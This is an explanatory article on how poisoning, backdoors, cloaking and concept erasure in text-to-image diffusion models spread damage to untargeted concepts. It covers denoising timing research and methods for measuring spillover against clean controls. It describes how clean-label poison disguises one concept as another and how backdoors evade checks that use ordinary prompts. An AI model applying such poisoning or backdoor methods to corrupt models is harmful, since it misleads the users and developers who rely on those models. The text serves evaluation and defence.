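# How poisoning or erasing one concept affects the rest of an image diffusion model

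## How diffusion models are trained and how one concept can be corrupted

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. These models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images, most of them from the web, so anyone who posts images online can try to influence what a future model draws. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) used about a hundred doctored images to make a model draw the wrong thing for one word, and they suspected that the harm would spread to other words. Companies that remove a subject from a finished model have a similar worry, since the removal may make the model worse at drawing subjects they meant to keep.

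Here, a concept is an object or style that a word in a prompt names, such as "dog" or "cubism". Spillover is any damage to concepts that nobody targeted.

### Noising and denoising

Training begins by spoiling good images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, take a clean image x_0, draw random noise e from a normal distribution, and mix the two:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

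In their set-up, the timestep t runs up to 1,000, and a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. At t = 100, the image has a weight of about 0.95 and the noise about 0.32. At t = 500, the weights are about 0.28 and 0.96, and at t = 1,000 almost nothing of the image remains.

The network receives the noisy image together with t and outputs an estimate of the noise, e_θ, where θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training lowers the average squared error

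L = E ‖e − e_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

over random images, random noise and random timesteps. The c is the caption. Ho and colleagues trained without one; text-to-image models add it.

The network cannot recover the exact noise, because many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one. Its best prediction is the average noise consistent with its input, according to the deep-learning monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that predicting the noise is mathematically equivalent to predicting the clean image. So for a very noisy input with the caption "a photo of a dog", the best prediction is roughly an average over the training pictures with such captions. Cat pictures under dog captions pull that average toward cats. Because the average is mainly over pictures with dog captions, an attacker can shift it without outnumbering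 the whole dataset. Shan and colleagues put the share of training images linked to "dog" at about 0.1%.

Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, and at each step the program subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds back a little fresh noise z:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − b_t / √(1 − a_t) · e_θ(x_t, t, c)) / √(1 − b_t) + s_t · z

Here b_t is the amount of noise that step t contributed during noising (a_t is the product of all the 1 − b up to t), and s_t sets the size of the fresh noise. At any point one can also solve the noising formula for x_0 and look at the network's current guess of the finished picture:

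x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · e_θ(x_t, t, c)) / √a_t

Ho and colleagues saw large features appear before details as a diffusion model generated an image. Timestep numbers increase with the amount of noise, so the early steps of generation, when the picture is mostly noise, have the high numbers.

One network does all of this, using the same weights at every step and taking the number t as an extra input. A text-to-image model also uses the same weights for every prompt. Ho and colleagues called their network 1,000 times per image. Current models need far fewer calls. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) uses 20 by default and four in a faster version, so a single early step can determine much of the image.

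### Latents, words and cross-attention

Running a large network over every pixel takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described the design behind Stable Diffusion, which works on compressed images instead, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They first train an image encoder that compresses a picture into a much smaller array, called the latent, and a decoder that turns latents back into pictures. Compressing by a factor of 8 on each side turns a 512 by 512 pixel picture into a 64 by 64 grid. The diffusion model then works entirely on latents. The formulas above stay the same, with a latent z in place of the image x, and the decoder runs once at the end.

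The prompt enters through a text encoder, τ, which turns the prompt y into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Inside the denoising network, cross-attention layers let those vectors steer regions of the image:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q = W_Q · φ(z_t), K = W_K · τ(y), V = W_V · τ(y)

Q has one row for each position in the image, computed from φ(z_t), the network's intermediate representation of the noisy latent. K and V have one row for each token. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of position and token. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each row of Q and K, keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V gives each position a weighted mix of information from the tokens, so a position with a heavy weight on "bird" gets mostly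 bird information. Averaging one token's weights over all the denoising steps gives a cross-attention map, a greyscale image showing where that token had its effect.

The learned weights W_Q, W_K and W_V are the same whether the prompt asks for a bird or a cathedral. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder along with the denoiser. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a later practice in which the image encoder and text encoder both stay fixed, whether the model is being trained from scratch or updated. Bad training data can therefore damage only the denoising network, including its cross-attention. Because the image encoder is fixed, an attacker who downloads a public copy can also work out beforehand what latent a doctored image will produce.

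Most leading systems now use transformers trained with a method called flow matching, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Flow matching mixes an image x_0 and noise e along a straight line, z_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · e, with t between 0 and 1, and the network predicts the direction from image to noise, e − x_0. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, shows that the flow matching loss is the noise-prediction loss with different weights on the noise levels.

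The change in architecture matters more here. Some of the new transformers keep cross-attention. Others put text and image tokens into one sequence, where each can influence the other. They use either the same weights for both kinds of token or separate weights, as Esser and colleagues do. These models have no separate cross-attention layer to inspect or repair, so a finding about cross-attention in Stable Diffusion XL, one of the older models that Shan and colleagues attacked, does not directly apply to them. But they still use one network for all noise levels and all prompts.

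### Scraped captions and continued training

Captions can be collected from the web in bulk as alt text, the short description of an image stored in a page. Shan and colleagues report that a training set usually has 500 million to 5 billion image-caption pairs, with little screening beyond an automatic check that each image and caption roughly match. More recently, the Lens team had GPT-4.1 write new captions, averaging 109 words, for all of their 800 million images, partly because web captions are often short and sometimes wrong. Recaptioning also removes any caption an attacker wrote, but it leaves the attacker's image in the data. It is hard to tell from outside how many developers take this much care, because even the sources and size of the training data are undisclosed for most of the leading models that Zeng and colleagues surveyed.

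Training from scratch starts from random weights and is expensive. Shan and colleagues cite 150,000 GPU hours, or about $600,000, for the first Stable Diffusion. Developers therefore often train an existing model further on new data, which is how Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were made. The amount of clean data that poison has to compete with differs greatly between the two cases. When Shan and colleagues trained a small model from scratch, its training data included on average 2,260 clean images related to each concept they attacked. The pretrained models they attacked had already been trained on about 986,000 such images per concept, but the further training used only 100,000 clean images across all subjects.

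Continued training changes a model even when the data is unpoisoned, so a before-and-after comparison mixes those changes with the effects of the poison. It is fairer to compare the poisoned model with a clean control, a copy of the original model given the same extra training on unpoisoned data.

### Poison, backdoors, cloaks and erasure

In concept poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data without changing the training code or the weights. The attacker picks a concept to corrupt, called the poisoned concept, and something for the model to draw instead, called the destination concept. In an example from Ding and colleagues, the poisoned concept is "bird" and the destination concept is "chandelier". Dirty-label poison pairs an ordinary photograph of a chandelier with a caption about a bird, a mismatch that anyone can see. Clean-label poison pairs the caption with a photograph of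 a bird, but the attacker makes small changes to the pixels so that the image encoder produces a latent like that of a chandelier. The caption still looks correct to a person. Neither kind of poison requires a special phrase in the prompt, so any user who asks for a bird may get a chandelier.

A backdoor, by contrast, has no visible effect until the prompt contains a trigger that the attacker chose. Shan and colleagues point out that the earlier backdoor attacks on diffusion models assume the attacker can alter the denoising steps or the training loss. Ding and colleagues mention a later attack that uses long descriptive prompts as triggers and does not change the training process. Asking for a poisoned concept by name will expose it, but a backdoored model can pass any check that uses only ordinary prompts.

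Image cloaks alter pixels in much the same way as clean-label poison, but artists apply them to their own work to protect it from style copying. A copyist trains a public model further on perhaps 20 pictures by one artist, which takes under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) shifts the features of each picture toward another style, so that the copyist's model learns the wrong one. *Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) both raises the denoising loss on the picture and pushes its latent toward that of a fixed pattern.

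Both tools are meant to spoil a small private copy of a model, and they work poorly against the base model that everyone else uses. When Shan and colleagues tried to poison a base model with Glaze, they needed about 800 images per concept, roughly as many as with plainly mislabelled images.

Cloaks also don't reliably protect pictures from imitation. Liang and Wu used a precision score, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble the originals. With DreamBooth, a common method of fine-tuning on a few images, Mist in its default setting lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.10. After they cropped and resized the cloaked pictures, the score rose to 0.72. Cropping and resizing are routine and require no knowledge of the cloak. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) finds that claims of protection fail most often against people who know about the cloak and work to remove it.

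In concept erasure, also called unlearning, a model's owner fine-tunes the weights or edits them directly to make the model stop drawing one concept while drawing everything else as before. The owner knows which concept to watch and can check related concepts, which the victim of a poisoning attack cannot do. Erasure and poisoning change the same kind of weights, so evidence about the spillover from one has some bearing on the other. The comparison is imperfect because an owner tries to protect the remaining concepts and a poisoner has no reason to.

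### The conjecture about coarse features

Shan and colleagues gave a reason to try many poisoning attacks on one model. They wrote that diffusion models often generate coarse features first ("a medium size animal") and then refine them into something specific, such as a dog, so a model must learn both coarse features and specific content from its training data. They conjectured that poison aimed at one concept "might have lasting impact on these high level coarse features". For example, "poisoning fantasy art will slightly degrade model's performance on all artwork". They concluded that enough such attacks could degrade the model as a whole.

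The example is worded more firmly than the general claim ("will" rather than "might"), but the loss it describes is slight and limited to artwork. They went on to test something slightly different, poisoning more and more concepts and measuring the model's overall performance. In 2023 they wrote that they did not yet fully understand the cause of their results. A model's failure under hundreds of attacks is consistent with the conjecture, but also with several other explanations, and it is little evidence about whether a single attack does slight harm.

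The conjecture depends on two things that different images share. The first is coarse properties, such as layout, large shapes and overall colour. For example, a picture of a dragon and a picture of a harbour at dusk can both have a dark mass on the left and an orange sky. The second is the network's weights, because the same network produces both images. The weights are shared by design, but experiments are needed to find out whether the network has learned something like "medium-sized animal" once and uses it for dogs, cows and wolves.

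Damage could spread through the shared weights without affecting coarse features. Suppose poison against "dog" shifts W_K and W_V. These matrices map similar text vectors to similar outputs, so "wolf" may also come out as a cat, in a good layout. That would be bleed-through, which is spillover to concepts related in meaning. Conversely, because the network receives the caption and the timestep as inputs, a change it learns for dog captions at high noise need not affect the early steps of generating a painting, even though both use every weight.

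Poison can affect coarse features because training draws timesteps at random, so a poisoned pair acts on the network at high noise as well as low. Some training recipes, such as that of *Lens*, favour high-noise timesteps. What a poisoned pair teaches at high noise depends on the destination concept. A cat under a dog caption still has roughly the right size and shape, while a fork under a handbag caption is wrong from the first step. If the conjecture is right, spillover should grow with this mismatch and appear as bad layout, shapes or colour in images that share those features with the poisoned ones. If shared weights alone explain the spillover, closeness in meaning should predict the damage better than this mismatch does, and the faults could just as well be in the details.

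Evaluating a model therefore means identifying which untargeted concepts it renders worse than a clean control does, and whether the problem lies in their coarse features or elsewhere.

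## When the coarse features of an image are settled

Shan and colleagues' conjecture depends on diffusion models settling coarse features before details. Ho and colleagues saw this order in their pictures, and later researchers have tried to find the steps at which particular properties settle, mostly by interrupting generation at some step, changing something, and checking what still varies in the finished pictures. If copies of a half-finished image all become dogs with different collars, the dog was settled by that step but the collar was not.

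### The frequency argument

The order in which an image's features settle follows partly from the statistics of images and noise, regardless of the network. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves. A wave of frequency 1 goes from light to dark and back once across the image, which is enough to represent a pale sky over dark ground. A wave of frequency 100 does this a hundred times, and such waves make up fur, grass and sharp edges. Natural images have far more power at low frequencies than at high ones, while the noise has equal power at all of them. As noise builds up, it therefore obscures the fine waves first and the broad ones last. Generation reverses this process, so the broad waves return before the fine ones.

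Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, express this as a signal-to-noise ratio. If C(f) is the variance of the clean images at frequency f, then

SNR(f) = a · C(f) / (1 − a)

where a is the a_t of the noising formula, close to 0 at the start of generation and close to 1 at the end. Suppose that C(f) = 100/f², an assumed spectrum with convenient numbers. The signal then exceeds the noise at all frequencies up to

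f = 10 · √(a / (1 − a))

This limit is about 1 in the early steps, at a = 0.01. It rises to 10 at a = 0.5 and about 99 at a = 0.99. In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, a is about 0.08 at timestep 500, so the limit is still only about 3 halfway through the steps.

A wave does not vanish completely as soon as the noise is stronger. If its strength varies between images according to a normal distribution, the best possible guess recovers a share SNR / (1 + SNR) of that variation. For the assumed spectrum, the shares are:

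| a | f = 1 | f = 10 | f = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (early) | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.99 (late) | over 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

Each wave becomes visible over a range of steps, and the ranges overlap, so no single step separates layout from detail.

The calculation leaves out the prompt. The words "at night" steer the network toward a dark picture even when its input is pure noise. The calculation also assumes that noise is added to pixels, but Stable Diffusion adds it to latents, whose spectrum need not fall off in the same way.

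### How a model commits to a class

The same comparison of signal with noise predicts when a model commits to one class of image. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, consider images from two very different classes, such as pandas and seashores. The direction in which such images vary most is then the one that separates the classes. Call the variance of the clean images in this direction Λ. After noising, the variance in that direction is

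a · Λ + (1 − a)

The first term comes from the difference between the classes and the second from the noise. As long as the noise term is much larger, noisy pandas and noisy seashores overlap, and the image could still become either. The classes separate when the two terms are about equal, which for large Λ happens near a = 1/Λ. Biroli and colleagues call this moment speciation. They measure noising time, here written u, so that a = e^(−2u), which puts speciation at u = ½ ln Λ.

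They tested the prediction by running generation up to some step, copying the partly generated image, and letting the two copies continue with different random noise. A classifier then checked whether both copies ended in the same class. Copies made near the start agreed about half the time, as expected by chance, and copies made late almost always agreed. Λ ranged from about 3 to 61 across five sets of images, and in each set the agreement rose near the predicted time. For ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, Λ was about 12, which puts the commitment near a = 0.08, close to timestep 500 in the schedule of Ho and colleagues.

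Biroli and colleagues also worked out why the change is abrupt, using two equal clusters of points in place of photographs. Early in generation, the forces on a noisy point act like a single valley, with its bottom midway between the clusters. Later the middle of the valley rises into a ridge with a new valley on each side. The point rolls into one of them, and the ridge soon becomes too high for it to cross back.

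Real images fall into many classes, some inside others. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) covers this case with a different test, which adds noise to a finished picture and then denoises it. If the picture shows a brown cat, denoising returns a brown cat after a little noise and may return anything after a great deal. In between, there can be a window of noise levels where the result is always a cat, but of any colour. The window opens when there is enough noise to make pictures of brown cats indistinguishable from pictures of other cats. It closes when noisy pictures of cats begin to overlap with noisy pictures of other things.

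The distances between groups of images determine where the window falls. Noising for a time u shrinks a distance D between two groups to D · e^(−u), while the noise has a size of about 1, so the groups blur together at about u = ln D. If brown cats are at most 10 units from other cats, and the nearest non-cat image is 100 units from any cat, the window runs from about 2.3 to 4.6. This estimate leaves out constants in Li and Chen's theorem. A feature therefore has a long window if its images are close together and far from the rest. Li and Chen prove that when the groups form a tree, such as animal, cat and brown cat, the model settles the broadest division first, then each narrower one in turn.

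Their proof assumes a network that makes no errors, so it does not show how a damaged model behaves. Later theoretical work has found similar behaviour in other types of model. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) derives it for discrete data, with the same criterion for speciation. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) covers models that generate two kinds of data together. Because the two kinds are linked, speciation happens at two different times, one for the features they share and one for the features that differ between them.

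### A class is not a low frequency

Experiments on photographs suggest that the low frequencies of an image do not contain coarse concepts such as "medium-sized animal". Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, noised and denoised ImageNet pictures with a model that takes no prompt or class label. They then ran each original and its new version through an image classifier and compared its responses to the two, layer by layer. The classifier's first layers respond to local details, such as edges and textures, and its last layer responds to the class.

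As the noise increased, local details changed gradually, while the class stayed the same until about halfway to pure noise and then changed suddenly. Beyond that point, the new pictures matched the originals better in local details than in class. A leopard became a butterfly with the same colours and black spots, and a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the headlights.

Ho and colleagues concluded that only large-scale features survive heavy noise, and Sclocchi and colleagues explicitly disagree. They may partly disagree about what counts as large-scale. An orange tint over half the picture is a low-frequency pattern that can survive heavy noise, but pictures of leopards and butterflies can both have it. Whether a picture shows a leopard or a butterfly depends on how its many parts fit together, and no single band of frequencies contains that information.

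Sclocchi and colleagues explain the sudden change with a toy grammar. A class consists of two parts, each made of two smaller parts, and so on through ten levels, down to 1,024 visible symbols. Each level uses 32 different symbols, and each symbol can break down into any of 8 interchangeable pairs. The rules therefore allow only a quarter of all possible pairs.

Suppose that noise leaves a probability p for the correct value of each visible symbol. The probability p′ for the correct symbol one level up is then approximately

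p′ = (p² + r · f · (1 − p²)) / (p² + f · (1 − p²))

Here f = 1/4 is the share of pairs that the rules allow, and r = 7/255 is the chance that a wrong but allowed pair still belongs to the correct parent. Applying the formula ten times gives the probability for the class. If p starts at 0.35, it rises to about 0.97, but if it starts at 0.25, it falls to about 0.03, no better than a guess among 32 classes. Neighbouring symbols contain enough information to correct each other's errors in the first case but not in the second. A small change in noise can therefore change the class while barely altering the details.

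*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) places the class transition somewhat closer to pure noise, at 0.6 to 0.7 of the full noising time, based on 128 runs from each of 344 starting images. At the transition, changes in distant parts of an image become correlated. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that the theories of Biroli and colleagues and of Li and Chen do not predict this correlation, because the data they model have no hierarchy of parts.

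### Switching the prompt partway

A simpler test for text-to-image models is to change the prompt during generation. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) begin with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person". At a chosen step they replace it with "a realistic photo of an old person" and let the model finish. They then use a vision-language model to check whether the person looks old. They repeat this for every step and 100 random starting noises to estimate how likely the new concept, here old age, is to appear when the prompt changes at a given step. They discard starting noises that produce the concept without the prompt change, and where too few remain, they also steer the model away from the concept.

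One study tested about 800 combinations of concept and setting on five models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. Time of day, weather, season, colour and style were settled early in denoising, age and gender around the middle, and accessories usually later still. In Stable Diffusion XL, a request for an accessory made with 41% of the timestep range left still worked half the time.

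Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which use flow matching, fixed most properties earlier than the other three models. For accessories, Stable Diffusion 3.5 needed 53% of the range to reach the same success rate. Noise schedules may explain part of the gap, since the same timestep can correspond to different amounts of noise in different models.

The setting also affected how late a concept could be added. In Stable Diffusion XL, Sammani and colleagues could add a baby to a playground later than to a bus stop, and medical scrubs to a hospital scene later than to a street. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to be in the prompt especially early. An evaluator who measures the timing for "horse" in a field may therefore get the wrong timing for "horse" indoors. Wording mattered less. Across five paraphrases of the same prompt, the success rates changed a little, but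 the overall pattern over the steps stayed the same.

Early switches meant to change one property also tended to alter others in the same image. Sammani and colleagues compared original and edited images with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The similarity was 0.93 when they switched at the point where a request succeeds 30% of the time, and 0.77 when they switched at the earlier point where it succeeds 90% of the time. This is compatible with the worry about coarse features, although it concerns properties within one picture rather than different concepts in one model.

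A prompt introduced at step 5 stays in place for every later step, so a successful switch may owe as much to step 20 as to step 5. The curve shows how late a prompt can be introduced and still work, but not which step caused the change. Attempts to remove a concept that was in the prompt from the start usually stopped working considerably earlier than attempts to add one. The step at which a feature such as "old" becomes fixed therefore depends on the test.

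### When the text stops mattering

Another approach is to remove the text prompt entirely. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began by measuring how much cross-attention output changes from one step to the next in *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition*. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 25 steps and 1,000 captions, the differences fell close to zero within 5 to 10 steps.

They then replaced the prompt with an empty one for part of the run. When they removed the prompt after step 10, the pictures looked almost the same, and their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, even improved slightly. When they left out the prompt for the first steps and supplied it afterwards, the FID became much worse. It was even worse than for pictures made with the prompt throughout but without guidance, the usual technique for strengthening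 a prompt's effect. The pattern held when they switched prompts at other steps, changed the total number of steps, or used other models.

Text can still change the image after step 10. In the same model, Sammani and colleagues could still add an accessory half the time with 46% of the timestep range left, which is later than step 10 of 25. Removing the prompt at step 10 changes little because the image already matches it, but a new prompt that conflicts with the image can still change it. FID can also miss small changes, such as a lost earring or a changed hat, because it compares whole sets of images.

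### Layout at the first step

Finished pictures alone cannot show when the network first has information about the layout. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, examined the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks that activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any one place. They labelled each feature with the objects that tend to appear where it is active. They could then use the features active at a given step to predict where each object in the prompt would end up.

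They tested this on 5,000 prompts and scored the predictions by overlap, which is the area that the predicted and actual regions share divided by the total area they cover. The overlap was already about 0.26 at the first of 50 steps, when the network's current guess of the finished picture (x̂_0 in the sampling formulas) had no recognisable content. An evaluator who looks only at these guesses would therefore think the layout was settled later than it was. The overlap stopped improving much by the middle of the run, although the features became more specific. For example, by the end the feature for a church no longer covered its doors and windows, probably because they had acquired features of their own.

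A prediction could succeed without the features affecting the picture, so Tinaz and colleagues also changed the features. In the early steps, they could force a bee, a book or a dog into a chosen quarter of the image. In the middle steps, this failed. In one case, a teacup in the chosen quarter turned into a book, but the original large book stayed where it was. In the last steps, the same change affected only small details.

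Tinaz and colleagues' results for style conflict with those of Sammani and colleagues, who found that style has to enter the prompt early. When Tinaz and colleagues boosted a "cartoon" feature early, the composition changed but the picture did not become a cartoon, as it did when they boosted the feature in the middle. Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict. Tinaz and colleagues changed the features for one stage and then let the original prompt guide the rest, whereas a switched prompt remains until the end. Adding a feature directly at every position may also have a stronger effect than a word in a prompt, so one intervention may be able to change a property that another no longer can.

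The evidence from inside the network is also narrower, covering one older model, three objects and three styles or scene types. Early changes required strong interventions, which Tinaz and colleagues attribute partly to connections that let information bypass the layer they edited. They hypothesize that newer transformers would behave similarly.

### Changing the order by changing the noise

If the coarse-to-fine order comes from the noise, different noise should give a different order. Falck and colleagues tested this by adding noise to each frequency in proportion to its power in the clean images, rather than equally across frequencies. C(f) then cancels out of the formula, and the signal-to-noise ratio is a / (1 − a) at every frequency. Models trained with this process, which they call EqualSNR, generated broad and fine waves at the same time.

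Images made with EqualSNR were about as good as those made with standard noise. Falck and colleagues compared the two under two schedules, matching them so that both kinds of noise destroyed the same average amount of information at each timestep. With one schedule and 1,000 steps, EqualSNR had a better FID on small photographs of objects (15.7 against 17.7) and on churches (19.8 against 23.2), and the two were nearly equal on faces. With the other schedule, standard noise was clearly better on faces and churches. These models had no prompts, and their images were at most 128 pixels wide. Still, a diffusion model can work without generating low frequencies first. Falck and colleagues also define a process that reverses the usual order.

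Standard noise destroys high frequencies within a few timesteps, so the model has few steps in which to restore them and does so imperfectly. A simple classifier using only the high frequencies could tell the standard model's pictures from real photographs with 62% to 65% accuracy, against about 52% for EqualSNR (chance is 50%). Slightly wrong fine texture can therefore be normal in an unpoisoned model, and determining whether poison made it worse requires a comparison with a clean control.

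### What early timing implies about poison

The results show that errors in the early steps would harm an image's layout, weather or class, and that later steps could do little to repair the harm. But all these experiments used unpoisoned models, so they do not show that poisoning causes such errors.

Poisoning can affect every denoising step because training mixes all noise levels. *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Bae, Jo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two parts of cross-attention, the attention weights, which change as the picture takes shape, and the conversion of words into visual features. This conversion uses W_V and an output matrix, and it is the same at every step. If poisoning alters the conversion for "dog", the model therefore gets altered dog features at every step. Whether this spoils the layout or the fur depends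 on how the rest of the network uses those features at each noise level.

Liu and colleagues found that the text hardly matters after step 10, which suggests that a fault in how the model responds to words does most of its harm before then. But their test removed prompts that already matched the image. A poisoned model that keeps pushing the image toward a cat in response to "dog" is more like a model that receives a new prompt, and new prompts can still change some properties after the midpoint. Poisoning might also damage self-attention, through which positions in the image exchange information. Liu and colleagues found that self-attention matters more in the late steps, so a fault there could spoil details and leave the layout intact.

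The type of fault also doesn't reliably identify the step where the error occurred. A picture in the wrong style might come from an error in an early step, based on the prompt-switching results, or in a middle step, based on the results of Tinaz and colleagues.

A more direct test is to split the steps of one run between two models. The poisoned model runs the early steps and a clean control runs the rest, then a second run from the same noise swaps the two. If an untargeted concept looks wrong only when the poisoned model ran the early steps, the damage arises in those steps. If it looks wrong only when the poisoned model ran the late steps, the conjecture about coarse features does not explain the damage. The test is most useful for ordinary poison, which acts on all steps, because some poisons and erasure methods act only at steps their designers chose.

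## How to measure damage to concepts that were not targeted

To look for spillover, an evaluator chooses test concepts at different distances from the altered one and generates pictures of them from the suspect model and a clean control, using the same prompts and random seeds. The evaluator then scores the pictures and checks whether the two models' scores differ by more than those of two clean training runs.

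### The clean control

The main error is to skip the control of harmless fine-tuning, which can also do a good deal of damage. In *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a text-to-image model on five ordinary pictures of one subject, such as a lamp, a dog or a lighthouse. They did this for ten subjects, with both DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion. Custom Diffusion adds a new token for the subject and otherwise changes only the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V.

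They then used each model as an image classifier. They added noise to a photograph, had the model predict that noise under each candidate caption, and chose the caption with the smallest average error. Accuracy fell on every set of photographs they tried, including these:

| Photographs | Original model | After DreamBooth | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) | 81.6% | 75.9% | 80.0% |
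| Pets | 86.9% | 82.6% | 83.5% |
| Food | 71.1% | 65.5% | 65.3% |
| Flowers | 50.0% | 46.6% | 47.7% |
| Aircraft | 23.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% |

Some classes lost far more than average. With DreamBooth, the worst flower class fell by 64 percentage points, and elsewhere the model generated microwaves, drills or laptops instead of vacuum cleaners. The worst result among many classes is partly due to chance, so the averages are better evidence.

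The generated pictures changed too. Laria and colleagues ran 10,000 user-written prompts, most of them unrelated to the new subject, and compared each picture with the original model's picture from the same seed. Almost all differed at least a little, and some no longer matched the prompt. Concepts close to the new subject drifted more than distant ones. Bleed-through also fades with distance, so without a control, an evaluator could find the same pattern of damage in a model that nobody poisoned.

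A good control is trained with the same number of steps, learning rate and clean data as the suspect model, but with more clean pairs in place of the poisoned ones. Ding and colleagues used this design to study cross-attention. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 once without poison, once with "fish" poisoned and once with "bird" poisoned, then prompted all three models for a bird, using the same seed. An evaluator who has only the finished suspect model can fine-tune the original model on a similar amount of other clean data, but this is a weaker control because the changes caused by fine-tuning may depend on which data is used.

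Erasure has no unpoisoned training set to compare against, so it needs a different control. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) compares an edit that pushes a model's internal activity toward "cat" with a random edit of the same strength. On 40 prompts for trucks, the two edits damaged the trucks equally, but only the cat edit added cats, in five pictures. On 40 prompts for dogs, only the cat edit removed the dogs. Damage to a distant concept can therefore come from the size of a change, regardless of its content. For an erased model, a comparable control would be a random change of equal size to the same weights.

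### Test concepts grouped by distance

Shan and colleagues measured how far other concepts were from a poisoned one by taking the straight-line distance between their vectors from CLIP's text encoder. On average, 5 concepts were within a distance of 3, 13 were between 3 and 6, 52 were between 6 and 9, and 1,929 were farther away. They treated concepts closer than 4.8 as related, a cut-off they took from the distances between synonyms.

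An average over randomly chosen concepts mostly describes concepts distant from the target, so severe damage to a few neighbours would barely affect it. Concepts labelled "unpoisoned" can also be close in meaning to poisoned ones. Ding and colleagues tested 500 nouns that they never poisoned, but about a fifth of these had a synonym in the pool from which they chose concepts to poison. Reporting near, middle and far concepts separately is safer.

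Distance between words is an imperfect guide to what a model treats as related. Shan and colleagues point out that "a dragon" and "fantasy art" often occur together but are far apart in CLIP's text space. The distances also depend on the encoder. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, found that nine of ten concepts overlapped with others in the CLIP text space of Stable Diffusion XL. They found no measurable overlap for any of five concepts in the text space of FLUX, which uses the T5 encoder. Distance cut-offs such as 3, 6 and 9 therefore do not carry over to a model with another encoder.

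Wang and colleagues instead grouped concepts by the activity they produce in the model's cross-attention layers. For each erased concept, they started with ten plausibly related concepts and kept those with the most similar average activity. They used unrelated concepts, such as "cactus" and "jellyfish", for comparison. This method failed on FLUX, which has no equivalent cross-attention layer, and their substitute measure showed almost full overlap even between unrelated concepts.

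An evaluator also has to decide which concepts count as untargeted. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) arranges concepts in a tree and treats everything below the erased concept as part of the intended erasure. It measures side effects by accuracy on all other concepts. A model owner who erases "dog" presumably wants "puppy" gone too, but if an attacker poisons "dog", damage to "puppy" is spillover.

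Testing the conjecture about coarse features also requires grouping concepts by appearance. If an attacker poisons "handbag", the evaluator could compare objects with a similar outline but an unrelated meaning, such as a padlock or a kettle, with objects that are equally distant in meaning but have a different shape. This grouping is only a proposal.

### Matched seeds

The seed fixes the random noise from which a picture starts. If both models use the same seeds and prompts, they start from the same noise, so the comparison needs fewer pictures. Wang and colleagues used each prompt's row number in their list as its seed for both the original and the erased models. Each concept still needs several seeds, since a single pair of pictures may be unusual.

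Comparing pictures made from the same seed before and after the model is altered measures how much they changed, but a separate score is needed to tell whether they got worse. For example, Laria and colleagues found that harmless customisation changed the brand and background of cars, yet the results were still good pictures of cars.

### Whether the picture matches the prompt

CLIP converts pictures and text into vectors. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the prompt's, so a higher score means a better match. Some papers multiply it by 2.5, the factor given in *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), so scores from different papers may not be comparable. The useful range is narrow, as Shan and colleagues report 0.33 for an unpoisoned Stable Diffusion XL and 0.20 for a model that outputs random noise.

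Ding and colleagues converted the score into an accuracy, defined as the share of pictures that score above 0.236. They chose this threshold because 10% of the pictures from benign Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored below it. That model's accuracy is therefore about 90% by construction, which does not mean that a tenth of its pictures are wrong. They inspected pictures by hand and judged the threshold fair for their models. But the same threshold gives 91.2% for benign Stable Diffusion 2.1, 88.2% for benign Stable Diffusion XL and 76.2% for a model they trained from scratch on clean data. An accuracy of 80% could therefore be a decline for one model and an improvement for another.

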